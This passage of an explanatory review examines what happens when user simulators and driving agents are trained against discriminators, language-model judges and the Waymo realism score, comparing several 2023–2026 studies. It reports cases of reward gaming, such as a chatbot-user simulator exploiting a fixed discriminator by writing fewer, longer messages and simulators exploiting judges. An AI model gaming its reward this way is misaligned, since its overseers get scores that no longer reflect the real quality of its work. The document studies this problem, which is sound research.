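| Slowing before corners (x) | Trained on the old agents | Retrained on the new agent only | Retrained on both, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical old agent) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 1 (typical visitor) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
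| 3 (typical new agent) | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Retraining the discriminator removes the reward for overshooting, but if the new agent is the only agent in the training data, the highest scores go to walkers that hardly slow down. The agent would then move back past its starting point, and this cycle of retraining and reversal could continue indefinitely. With both the old and new agents in the training data, D peaks at about x = 1.3, close to the visitors' average.

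Keeping old data also has a drawback. Once the agent matches the visitors exactly, a discriminator that still trains half on the old agents gives 0.55 at x = 1 and 0.65 at x = 3, so the agent still has a mild incentive to overshoot. Later rounds of retraining should limit the overshoot, because the discriminator will then train on data that includes it.

### Simulated users for chatbots

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed discriminator with a retrained one in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. Their program, UserLM-2.0, simulates a person using a chatbot. It receives a short description of what the user wants, such as topics for a cybersecurity workshop, and writes the user's messages one at a time in response to the chatbot.

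Existing user simulators tended to fail in one of two ways. An ordinary chatbot told to act as a user stayed on task but wrote long, polished messages and revealed most of its requirements at once. A model trained to predict real users' messages sounded more like a person but wandered off task or ended the conversation early.

The researchers started with the second kind. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, on users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations from which they had kept 199,249. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward:

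reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts talking as the chatbot, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the messages mention. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once every goal has come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending it sooner. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation a probability above 0.5 of being real, and 0 otherwise.

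The discriminator, a language model about a twentieth the size of the simulator, reads the task description and all the user's messages but none of the chatbot's replies. When the researchers included the replies, it could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly, because different chatbots had written the replies in each set. This difference was an irrelevant cue, like the pause at the end of every human recording in the navigation study. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 training steps, taking half of its simulated conversations from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, a mix similar to that in the last column of the walker table.

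To check the results, Gul and colleagues used three detectors that had supplied no reward. They trained the first separately for each simulator and the second on the output of all the simulators together. The third was Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text. A conversation counted as natural if at least one detector gave it a score of 50 or more out of 100.

| Version of the simulator | Own detector | General detector | Pangram | Passed as natural |
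|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Discriminator trained once | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| Discriminator retrained (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |

*Detector scores are averages, and higher means more like a real user.*

Training against the fixed discriminator made the simulated users much easier to tell from real ones. Only 11.3% of conversations passed, compared with 42.0% when naturalness earned no reward. In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. This is divergence under training in the full sense, because the reward rose while three outside measures of the same property fell.

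The all-or-nothing reward did not prevent it. In the walker example, a cut-off at D = 0.5 would give the same reward at x = 1 and x = 3, so the agent would neither gain nor lose by overshooting. Any other part of the reward could then push the agent to the extreme. The coverage reward may have done so here, because long messages mention more goals.

### Did retraining solve the problem?

Retraining the discriminator helped. UserLM-2.0, which was trained this way, scored better on all three detectors than the version with no naturalness reward, and far better than the version with a fixed discriminator. It also produced the highest share of valid conversations of any simulator in the study. The researchers counted a conversation as valid if it passed as natural, met the quality check, ended properly and covered at least 80% of the goals. For UserLM-2.0 the share was 46.2%, up from 27.8% before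 reinforcement learning, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

Gul and colleagues also conclude that their training improved the simulator's task performance without sacrificing its naturalness. The pass rate supports this, since it rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, but a conversation needs to fool only one of three detectors to pass. After reinforcement learning, the finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, was easier for two of them to recognise. Its average score from its own detector, the strictest measure in the study, fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and its average from the general detector fell from 50.7 to 36.1, while its Pangram score rose.

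Part of this is a trade-off between staying on task and sounding natural, since training on the task rewards without naturalness lowered all three scores. But the trade-off can't easily explain all of it, because when the researchers removed the coverage and termination rewards and kept naturalness, the simulator's own detector scored it 2.7, while Pangram's score rose to 78.8. (The discriminator was given the task description, so it still rewarded coverage indirectly.) The simulator had apparently learned habits that scored well with each discriminator in turn but that a new one could still detect.

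The training run fits this account. At each stage, the simulator could fool the current and earlier discriminators, and each retrained discriminator could recognise the simulator's earlier writing. A fresh discriminator would ideally average about 50, far above the actual 9.4. Training lasted only 156 steps, enough for about six rounds of retraining, so more rounds might have narrowed the gap.

Simpler statistics are also mixed. In real conversations, 38.8% of users' goal mentions were repeats, compared with 39.0% in UserLM-2.0's. But real users needed a median of 34 words per goal, while UserLM-2.0 used 59, up from 54 before reinforcement learning. The study had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have noticed any of this.

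### A language model as the judge

A discriminator of this kind learns from examples of the simulator's own output. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used a large general-purpose language model as the judge, giving it written instructions and never retraining it. Their method, Turing-RL, trains a simulator to imitate particular people. The judge reads some of a user's earlier conversations or Reddit threads, then two replies to the same new message, one from the user and one from the simulator. It rates which reply is real on a scale from 1 (definitely the user's) to 7 (definitely the simulator's), where 4 means that it can't tell.

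In one example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the chatbot offered to explain the water cycle. The real user then asked whether it was safe to drink the rain, while the simulator asked what the water cycle is. The judge gave the simulator a 3. It rated the simulated question a perfectly logical next step, but this user typed in lower case and often left out question marks, and the simulated question did neither.

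For a score s, the reward is:

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A 4 therefore earns 0.5, and a 5, 6 or 7 earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the score because a reply that seems much more human than a real human's is a sign that the simulator is exploiting the judge, which they had seen in preliminary runs. They also subtracted a penalty when a reply was much shorter or longer than the real one, which prevents the exploit used by the simulator with the fixed discriminator. The judge's instructions list other faults to penalise, including overuse of dashes and phrases such as "let's break this down".

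The cap limits overshooting but doesn't rule it out. A score of 4 means the simulator's reply looks as human as the real one, and a 5 means it looks somewhat more human. The simulator still gets a higher reward for a 5, an incentive that a cap at 4 would have removed.

The researchers compared Turing-RL with three other versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. SFT-Init was trained only to predict users' replies, and the others all started from it. Sim-RL was rewarded for saying roughly what the real user had said, and Logprob-RL for reasoning that made the real reply more probable. To check the results, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model from the training judge, rate the replies by the same criteria. It rated Turing-RL above the other versions on both chat and Reddit, by a wide margin on chat.

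This second judge might share the first one's blind spots, so the human results are more informative. The researchers recruited 360 people, who each saw a user's history and then picked the real reply from ten pairs. The three versions they tested had these win rates against real users:

| Version | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Init | 49% ± 6 | 41% ± 5 |
| Sim-RL | 50% ± 6 | 52% ± 5 |
| Turing-RL | 57% ± 5 | 50% ± 5 |

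On Reddit, training with the judge raised the win rate from 41% to 50%, which is an improvement whether the goal is to pass as the user or to match them, but the similarity reward did about as well. On chat, SFT-Init was already at about the human level of 50% before the judge supplied any reward. Turing-RL raised the win rate to 57%, which Wang and colleagues count as the best result, although it is about seven points above the human level.

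Claude also rated how closely each reply fitted the particular conversation and user, and the result supports the same conclusion. On chat, it scored Turing-RL's replies higher than the real users' own. Real people send vague messages and change the subject, as the user who asked about drinking rain did.

The outside measures mostly rose along with the reward, so these results don't show the kind of divergence that the fixed discriminator produced, though on chat the human measure rose too far. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could learn to exploit a judge's systematic blind spots, and they treat their human results as partial reassurance. They advise reading those results as a check on broad trends, particularly on Reddit, where people found the task harder.

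### Why did language-model judges fail in one study and work in the other?

Gul and colleagues had also tried using language models as judges. When the simulator's naturalness reward was a judge's rating from 1 to 5, 14.0% of its conversations passed as natural. When the judge instead had to pick the real conversation from a pair, 24.5% passed. With no naturalness reward, 42.0% passed. Under these judges, the average message eventually grew to as many as 400 words. The researchers conclude that developers should limit the use of such judges for naturalness.

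Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The judge in the UserLM-2.0 study had 9 billion parameters, while Turing-RL's had 397 billion, much more detailed instructions, and samples of the user's own writing for comparison. Turing-RL's length penalty and cap also prevented two kinds of exploitation, and its simulator wrote one reply at a time with no list of goals to cover.

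The two studies also measured success differently, Gul and colleagues with trained detectors and Wang and colleagues with people and another language model. People and classifiers notice different things, so Turing-RL's replies might do badly against a detector trained to recognise them. Until someone runs that test, we can say only that a fixed language-model judge can make simulated users seem more human-like to people.

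### Harder to detect, further from the human reply

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (November 2025) had nine openly available language models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. When the models' only guidance was a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model. None of the models was trained against a judge, so this result is not further evidence of divergence.

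The researchers tried to lower that figure. Showing the model ten of the user's own replies cut the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts from the user's past cut it by another 2 to 10. The description of the user made almost no difference, and further training on human replies helped some models but made others easier to detect. Finally, each model wrote 20 replies to every post and a second classifier picked the one that looked most human, which typically cut accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. After all these changes, the first classifier still recognised AI replies with 70 to 80% accuracy.

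Most of these models were small even for 2025. Newer ones do not seem to escape detection just by being more capable. In the UserLM-2.0 study, GPT-5.6-Sol played a user and passed as natural only 10.2% of the time.

The last step in this procedure is a mild form of optimisation against a judge. Replies chosen because they scored well with the first classifier, which took the text itself as input, also scored better with the second, which used simple features such as word length and toxicity. Choosing the best of 20 was evidently too little optimisation to raise the score from one judge without also raising the score from the other.

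Pagan and colleagues scored how close each reply was in meaning to what the real user had written, on a scale where 1 is identical. The settings that made replies hardest to detect also lowered the median similarity, from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. The researchers describe a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and matching what the real user meant.

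Their selection experiment suggests something weaker. They also picked, from each set of 20, the reply closest in meaning to the real one.

| Replies | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User description only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best settings, least detectable of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best settings, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

*Median similarity to the real reply.*

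The least detectable replies were about as close in meaning as unselected replies from the same settings. Most of the loss in closeness therefore came from the change of settings, and selecting for undetectability added little or nothing to it. The two methods picked the same reply 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. This fits with the two qualities being almost unrelated, since the overlap should have been below chance if they were opposed. A team that selects for one quality gives up the chance to select for the other, but doesn't have to make it worse.

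Training with a judge made Turing-RL's replies both more convincing and closer in content to the real ones than SFT-Init's, so there is no general trade-off between the two. Turing-RL's replies were as close in content as those of Sim-RL, which was trained on that measure.

It is also unclear how high the similarity score should be. The same person could answer the same post in many ways, so even a second reply from the real user would score below 1. Pagan and colleagues did not measure that score, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.20 could be a loss of meaning or ordinary variation in what people say.

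## What happens when several measures are added into one score?

A team that wants simulated users to be hard to detect and close in meaning to real ones can add the two measures and optimise the total. It must then choose weights, which set how much a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. The best-documented score of this kind comes from driving simulation, where researchers have tested what the total rewards and trained agents directly on it.

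The self-driving car company Waymo launched its Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023, in which entrants build simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians for testing self-driving cars. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe the faults of two simpler methods. Simulated road users that replay a recording never leave their planned route, so they look much more aggressive than real people once the car under test departs from what happened in the recording. Those that follow hand-written rules tend to be too accommodating.

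### From 32 runs to one number

The entrant's program receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. The scoring program compares these runs with what the recorded people did in the same eight seconds:

1. For each road user, it measures features such as speed at every step, pools the values from all 32 runs, and sorts them into a histogram.
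2. It looks up each value from the recording in this histogram to see what probability p the simulator gave it. The likelihood L for a feature is the geometric mean of these probabilities over all n recorded values.
3. It multiplies each feature's likelihood by a fixed weight w and adds up the results. The final score is the average over all scenes.

For a single scene, the calculation is:

L = exp((1/n) × Σ log p)

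score = Σ w × L

This is the *realism meta-metric*. According to *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026), each histogram has 20 bins, and only the self-driving car and up to eight other road users per scene count towards the score.

Suppose a recorded car waits at a light for four seconds and then drives at a steady speed for four. If the simulated cars also wait half the time, the histogram gives waiting and driving a probability of 0.5 each, so L is 0.5. If they wait a quarter of the time, L is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. If they never wait, L is close to zero. A simulated car that drives and then waits also gets 0.5, because the histogram doesn't record the order of events.

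No simulator can score above 0.5 on that recording, even by copying it. Montali and colleagues entered 32 copies of each recording and scored 0.722 overall, which they treat as a practical upper bound. Another person in the same situation would drive a little differently and score lower than a copy. Nobody knows how much lower, because Waymo recorded only one future for each scene. The challenge therefore has no human reference score, so a team can't tell when its agents have become as human-like as another human would be.

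The score does reward some variety, which many distance measures discourage. When Montali and colleagues tested one model, it scored 0.338 with its single most likely run repeated 32 times and 0.421 with 32 different runs.

### Why distance from the recording is left out

Montali and colleagues left average displacement error out of the sum. It measures the mean distance between a simulated road user and the recorded one at the same moment, but a road user usually has several realistic options for what to do next. A simulated car that turns left where the recorded driver turned right ends up far from the recording, even though both turns may be normal. Ahmadi and colleagues add that once a simulated car has departed from the recording, perhaps to avoid an accident, swerving back to the recorded car's position may not be the most realistic next move.

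In the 2023 results, the winning entry had a realism score of 0.645, while a baseline that repeated its most likely run scored 0.575. The baseline was closer to the recordings, though, at an average distance of 2.5 metres compared with the winner's 3.9.

A more lenient version counts only the closest of the 32 runs, so a simulator isn't penalised for also producing other possibilities. Researchers usually publish this figure, *minADE*, beside the realism score. Because it isn't part of that score, it offers a limited check on agents trained to raise the score.

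### The weights, and how they changed

Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of the other measures, to promote safety. Their published scores fit weights of 0.18 for these two and 0.09 for the rest. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights for 2025:

| Measure | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 |
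|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.09 each | 0.05 each |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Collision (yes or no) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Off-road (yes or no) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Running a red light (yes or no) | – | 0.05 |

The share of the score given to the four measures of how a road user moves fell from 36% to 20%, while the share given to collisions and off-road events rose from 36% to 50%.

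Waymo also revised the measures themselves. In December 2023, it corrected how it detected collisions and off-road events; Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* preserves the earlier results. In March 2024, according to *Sim Agents*, it smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, modelled vehicles as capsules rather than boxes, fixed errors at overpasses and adjusted the histogram bins. In 2025, Waymo added the red-light measure and applied the time-to-collision measure only to vehicles.

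These revisions make scores from different years incomparable. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won the 2023 challenge, scored 0.5168 at the time. Montali and colleagues give its best version 0.645 after the December correction, and Ahmadi and colleagues give it 0.7469 under the 2025 weights. Changes to the scoring account for this rise of 0.23. The runner-up's score, first reported by Qian, Xiu and Tian in *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), also rose, from 0.4697 to 0.608. Some researchers still use old weights under the same name, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does with the double weights of 2023.

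The weights can decide which of two agents ranks higher. Pei and colleagues list the separate measures for eight leading entries in 2025. One of them, TrajTok, builds its movements partly from hand-written rules, which Pei and colleagues say makes its driving less human-like. Another, CLSFT, learned from human recordings and beat TrajTok on all four measures of movement. TrajTok still ranked higher, with 0.7852 against 0.7846, because it did better on collisions and off-road events. The 2023 weights would reverse the order, giving CLSFT 0.6949 and TrajTok 0.6944 from the same figures.

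Every real entry is imperfect, and the weights determine which imperfections lower the score most. A simulator that matched human driving perfectly would do as well as possible on every measure, so its ranking would not depend on the weights.

### What Cornelisse found

Cornelisse tested what the score rewards by computing it for altered copies of human recordings. She first used scenes without collisions or off-road events, where exact copies of the recordings scored 0.820 and a policy that acted at random scored 0.454. Because the random policy scored more than half as much as the recordings themselves, a score of 0.6 is much less impressive than it sounds.

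Next she added artificial collisions to the copies and left everything else unchanged. With one collision in each of the 32 runs, the score fell by 0.25, the entire weight of the collision measure, to 0.57. When she put many collisions into a single run, the score hardly changed, because the measure records only whether a road user collided at any point in a run.

The measure estimates how likely a collision is, and a road user that crashes in all 32 runs is much more dangerous than one that crashes in only one. Cornelisse correctly objects that hitting something once is very different from hitting it ten times, and ignoring severity is a real omission. But the measure's weight is a more serious problem, because a quarter of the score depends on a label that is often wrong.

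In 5,000 scenes that Cornelisse sampled from the training data, an average of 4.2% of the human trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% contained an off-road event. The length of the recordings supports her view that the collisions are labelling errors. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so if 4.2% of the trajectories contained a real collision, the average road user would crash every three or four minutes.

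Cornelisse's hypothetical error-free driver, who copies the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road, scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) compares this score with the 0.82 for exact copies, although she measured the 0.82 on the cleaned scenes and the 0.72 on the random sample. The comparison is probably still about right, because Ahmadi and colleagues got 0.829 for exact copies on ordinary scenes.

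The geometric mean is why a few bad labels can lower a score so much. Suppose a scene has nine scored road users, and the data wrongly marks one as having collided. A simulator with no collisions in any run gives that event a probability of about 0.003 (a smoothing rule keeps it from being zero). The geometric mean over the nine road users then falls to about 0.52, and the scene loses about 0.12 of its total score.

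### How much would a real agent lose?

Cornelisse's comparison probably exaggerates the penalty for driving well. The exact copy collides in just those scenes where the data contains a collision, and no simulator could predict all of those collisions from one second of traffic. The imaginary driver may be impossible too. She created it by setting every collision and off-road marker to "no", but if the map places a parked car off the road at the start, no driving policy can prevent it from being off the road in the first moment of the simulation.

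Less artificial evidence supports the same criticism. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy trained by reinforcement learning avoided the edge in all its runs and scored much lower than the less careful policy it was developed from. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents that practised mostly against one another scored 0.725, while a pure imitator scored 0.755 although it collided more and completed fewer tasks. The gap in the second paper need not come from bad labels, since the imitator may also have moved more like people.

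The clearest case comes from a related Waymo challenge in 2025, in which entrants also had to place the road users at the start of each scene. It used the same weights but scored every simulated object instead of a selected few. *SHRED* (Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry built mainly from hand-written rules. At first, its cars drove straight ahead at constant speed. Giving them a traffic model that avoids collisions raised the overall score but lowered the interaction score from 0.719 to 0.705, because the simulator now produced fewer collisions than the data contained.

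Fauth and colleagues had noticed that recorded collisions were most common in scenes with many pedestrians, so they made every second pedestrian collide with something whenever a scene had more than four. This raised the interaction score to 0.723 and the total from 0.616 to 0.624. They do not believe that pedestrians behave this way. They think the collisions in the data are probably all noise, and they give the trick as an example of the undesirable behaviour that the score encourages.

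This is an example of Goodhart's law in which people did the optimising. The gain of 0.008 is small and was measured on a sample of 430 scenes, but exact copies of the recordings scored only 0.692 on that sample. Forcing collisions closed about a tenth of the remaining gap to that score, even though the designers judged that it made the simulation worse.

### Does the criticism depend on the target?

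Montali and colleagues had anticipated part of this dispute. They define realistic agents as ones that match the distribution of real driving, which includes distracted people, close calls and crashes. Several entrants in 2023 filtered out runs with collisions. Montali and colleagues recognise that people prefer collision-free simulations, but argue that the filter removes rare events that belong in the distribution. A simulation has failed as a test if a badly designed self-driving car never hits anything in it.

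Cornelisse acknowledges in her footnotes that the challenge was meant for matching a distribution, not for judging cars that will drive on real roads. She is mainly interested in policies that will share the road with people. The codebase she used, which Emerge Lab maintains, also changes the task slightly by giving each simulated driver a destination. It therefore tests how the driver gets there, not whether the simulator can predict where a person was going.

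Some of her objections depend on this choice of target. If the recorded collisions were real, a simulator for testing cars ought to reproduce them, and a perfect driver would deserve a lower score. Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and off-road events as hard limits, separate from the measure of human-likeness. This makes sense for a car that has to fit in with human traffic, but in a simulator it would remove the events that Montali and colleagues want to keep.

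The objection about labels applies to both targets. If the tracking software wrongly places a pedestrian inside a car, a simulator that reproduces the mistake is matching the software's behaviour, not people's. Montali and colleagues say that the data contains few real examples of rare events such as crashes. Most of the collisions that simulators must reproduce to score well are therefore probably not the ones their argument is about.

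Losing the timing is also a fault for either purpose. A driver who brakes before a crossing and one who brakes just after it can have identical speed histograms. Montali and colleagues accepted this deliberately, so that a simulator wouldn't have to reproduce each action at the exact moment it was recorded. But pooling all eight seconds allows more freedom than that requires, and a self-driving car needs to encounter other people's actions at plausible moments.

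*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* responds to these problems by using the Waymo score only as a secondary measure. Its main measure is the share of generated scenes that are physically plausible, which avoids rewarding false collisions. But a scene can be physically plausible even if no one in it drives as people do.

### Training agents on the score

Two teams have used the Waymo score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both started from SMART, a network with only 7 million parameters that predicts each road user's next half-second of movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

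Pei and colleagues call their version SMART-R1. They first trained the network on human recordings, including a stage that taught it to recover from its own deviations. Then they had it simulate whole scenes. They reinforced its choices when a scene scored above 0.77 and discouraged them when it scored below. A KL penalty kept the network close to its earlier behaviour. Finally, they trained it on human recordings again to restore any behaviour it had lost while being trained on the reward.

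SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, the highest on the leaderboard when it was submitted. CLSFT, which is SMART trained only on recordings, scored 0.7846. About three-fifths of the 0.0012 gain came from the off-road measure, which has a large weight and unreliable labels. About a fifth came from the measures of movement.

In a smaller test, Pei and colleagues tried three standard reinforcement learning algorithms with the same aim, and all three lowered the score they were meant to raise, from 0.7734 to between 0.7611 and 0.7701. Raising the threshold from 0.77 to 0.78 also took the score below its starting point.

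Ahmadi and colleagues had to solve another problem, which is that the score applies to a whole set of runs and doesn't indicate which of them helped. Their method, RLFTSim, leaves out one run at a time and computes the score of the rest:

reward for run i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without run i

A run gets a positive reward if the set would be worse without it. This can reward an unusual run for covering something that people do but the other runs missed. The method is therefore better suited to matching a distribution than one that gives every run the same reward.

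On the full validation set of 44,097 scenes, RLFTSim raised SMART's score from 0.7804 to 0.7830. The standard errors are about 0.0003, so the improvement is real but small. RLFTSim raised the score of a version of SMART with much less training from 0.7507 to 0.7642, which suggests that the method helps more when the starting model is weaker.

Both papers present their agent as the best available, with test scores of 0.7858 for SMART-R1 and 0.7867 for RLFTSim. But Ahmadi and colleagues gave every agent a perfect score for obeying red lights, because older entries had not been scored on this. With the same adjustment, SMART-R1 would also get 0.7867.

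### Did the gains carry over to other measures?

Ahmadi and colleagues compared several rewards on a fifth of the validation scenes:

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | Average distance from recording | Distance of closest run (minADE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SMART) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m | 1.30 m |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m | 1.31 m |
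| Fewer collisions and off-road events, shorter distance | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m | 1.32 m |
| Fewer collisions and off-road events | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m | 1.36 m |

Training on the realism score reduced collisions, but this doesn't settle whether the score encourages them. SMART collided more often than the recorded humans appear to, so reducing collisions also brought the agents closer to the labels. RLFTSim's collision rate of 4.53% is close to the 4.2% that Cornelisse found in her sample of recordings. The agents with the lowest rates of collisions and off-road events did not improve on the realism score. Cornelisse's argument predicts something like this, but these agents also drifted furthest from the recordings, which could have lowered their scores on other measures.

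The two distances, which are not part of the score, moved in opposite directions. The average run came slightly closer to the recording, while the closest run moved slightly further away. This would happen if the runs had become less varied, with fewer bad ones and fewer lucky ones. On the full validation set, the closest run's distance rose from 1.302 to 1.315 metres, an increase of about three standard errors.

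That 1% increase is weak evidence that the score no longer tracks realism. Displacement error rose under every reward the researchers tried, including one that rewarded keeping it low, so the increase may be a side effect of this kind of training. Displacement error is also a questionable measure of realism, which is why Waymo left it out of the sum.

SMART-R1's results are similarly ambiguous. In a test on 2% of the validation scenes, adding reinforcement learning raised the realism score from 0.7734 to 0.7740 and the closest run's distance from 1.398 to 1.422 metres. But a second round of training on human recordings, without reinforcement learning, raised the distance almost as much, to 1.419. On the full test set, the finished agent had the shortest distance of the eight entries that Pei and colleagues list, at 1.289 metres. The change in realism score may be noise. If scores vary between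 scenes as much as they do in Ahmadi and colleagues' data, each score's standard error is about 0.002 for a sample this small, though testing both agents on the same scenes reduces the uncertainty in the difference.

Neither team showed that training on the score made agents less human-like, but neither tested this properly. They did not ask people to compare the simulated traffic with real traffic, or train a new discriminator to tell the two apart, as Gul and colleagues did with simulated chatbot users. The optimisation was also fairly mild, since both teams used KL penalties and gained less than 0.01 on an already well-trained network. Ahmadi and colleagues accept that the score is only a proxy for realism, and that its inadequacies may partly explain the recent levelling-off.

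The leaderboard could not settle the question either. The eight entries in Pei and colleagues' table range from 0.7814 to 0.7858, a spread of 0.0044. Changing how two yes-or-no labels were filled in lowered the score of Cornelisse's imaginary driver by about 0.1, more than 20 times that spread.

### Adding up measures of conversation

Researchers have also begun to build combined scores for chatbots. HAL (2026) derives traits from Turing test transcripts and merges them into a reward. An alignment score from the same year averages ratios of text statistics.

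Taking traits from transcripts bases the choice of what to score on evidence rather than a designer's guess. But a chatbot can overshoot a trait, for example by becoming more informal than people are, unless the combined reward includes a human reference value for each trait.

Ratios have such a reference built in, because an agent that matches people has a ratio of 1. But an average of several ratios can equal 1 even when the agent doesn't match people. Suppose real users write 10 words per message and ask two questions per conversation, while a simulated user writes 15 words and asks one question. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their average is exactly 1, although the simulated user differs from real users on both measures.

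Always dividing the smaller number by the larger stops errors from cancelling, because no ratio can exceed 1. The simulated user then gets 0.67 and 0.5, which average 0.58. But a high ratio can still make up for a low one. Ratios of 1 and 0.2 have the same average as 0.6 and 0.6, although a simulated user who asks a fifth as many questions as real people might be useless for testing a chatbot that relies on users asking questions.

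Gul and colleagues' simulated users show how an average could mislead a team. Before reinforcement learning, the ratio of the simulator's score to real users' was 0.26 with its own detector and 0.60 with Pangram, an average of 0.43. After training for naturalness without the separate task rewards, the ratios were 0.03 and 0.93, and the average rose to 0.48. A team that looked only at the average would have concluded that its simulated users had become more human-like, even though the simulator's own detector could now identify them almost every time.

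## How else can several measures be combined?

An average can rise even when one of the scores in it falls sharply, as happened with the simulated users. A team that wants to avoid this can rank agents by their worst score, or set a minimum for one measure and maximise another. It can also publish all the scores without merging them.

Suppose a team has built three versions of the office walker and scores each from 0 to 1 on how human its motion looks, how often it reaches the door, and how well people in the corridor can coordinate with it.

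| Agent | Motion | Completion | Fit with partners | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A has the highest average score. It moves very well but reaches the door only one time in five. B ranks first under the worst-score rule. If the team requires completion of at least 0.6 and then chooses the best motion among the remaining agents, it gets C.

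In a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. If completion counts for 37% instead of a third, and the other two measures split the rest, C ranks first. If motion counts for 10% and the others for 45% each, B ranks first.

Under the worst-score rule, strengths can't make up for a weakness, so an agent's result improves only when its lowest score does. The rule also depends on a score such as 0.64 meaning the same on every scale. If the team marked motion more harshly, halving all three motion scores, the worst scores would be 0.20, 0.33 and 0.40, and C would replace B as the winner even though no agent had changed.

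With a minimum, any score below it is unacceptable and all scores above it count as equally good. An agent with a completion score of 0.59 is rejected, however well it moves. This suits properties that people don't want to trade away, which is why Cornelisse proposed hard limits on collisions for cars. But a team has to choose the level, and the rule in the example doesn't include fit with partners, on which C is the worst of the three.

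Reporting each measure separately leaves these judgements to whoever uses the agent. An agent can be ruled out on the scores alone only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, which isn't the case here. A studio that needs background characters might choose A, since nobody will check whether they arrive. However, reinforcement learning needs a single number, so separate scores can be used to report results but not as the reward.

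The average and the worst score are two ends of one scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula for pooling uncertain estimates of a reward, and the same arithmetic works on the walkers' scores:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

A large β gives the average, and a β close to zero gives the worst score.

| β | A | B | C |
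|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

As β falls, the winner changes from A to C to B. Choosing the plain average or the plain minimum therefore also means choosing how pessimistic to be, at one extreme or the other.

### Staying close to a human anchor

The KL penalty combines a task reward with closeness to an anchor policy, which in this case is a policy cloned from human recordings. Let τ(a | o) be the probability that the anchor takes action a when it observes o, and π(a | o) the agent's probability. The divergence for that observation is:

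KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a | o) × log(τ(a | o) / π(a | o))

Training then minimises:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × average of KL(τ‖π)

The average is over observations from the agent's own rollouts, so the anchor also influences the agent in places where no recorded person went. The weight λ sets how much task reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the anchor.

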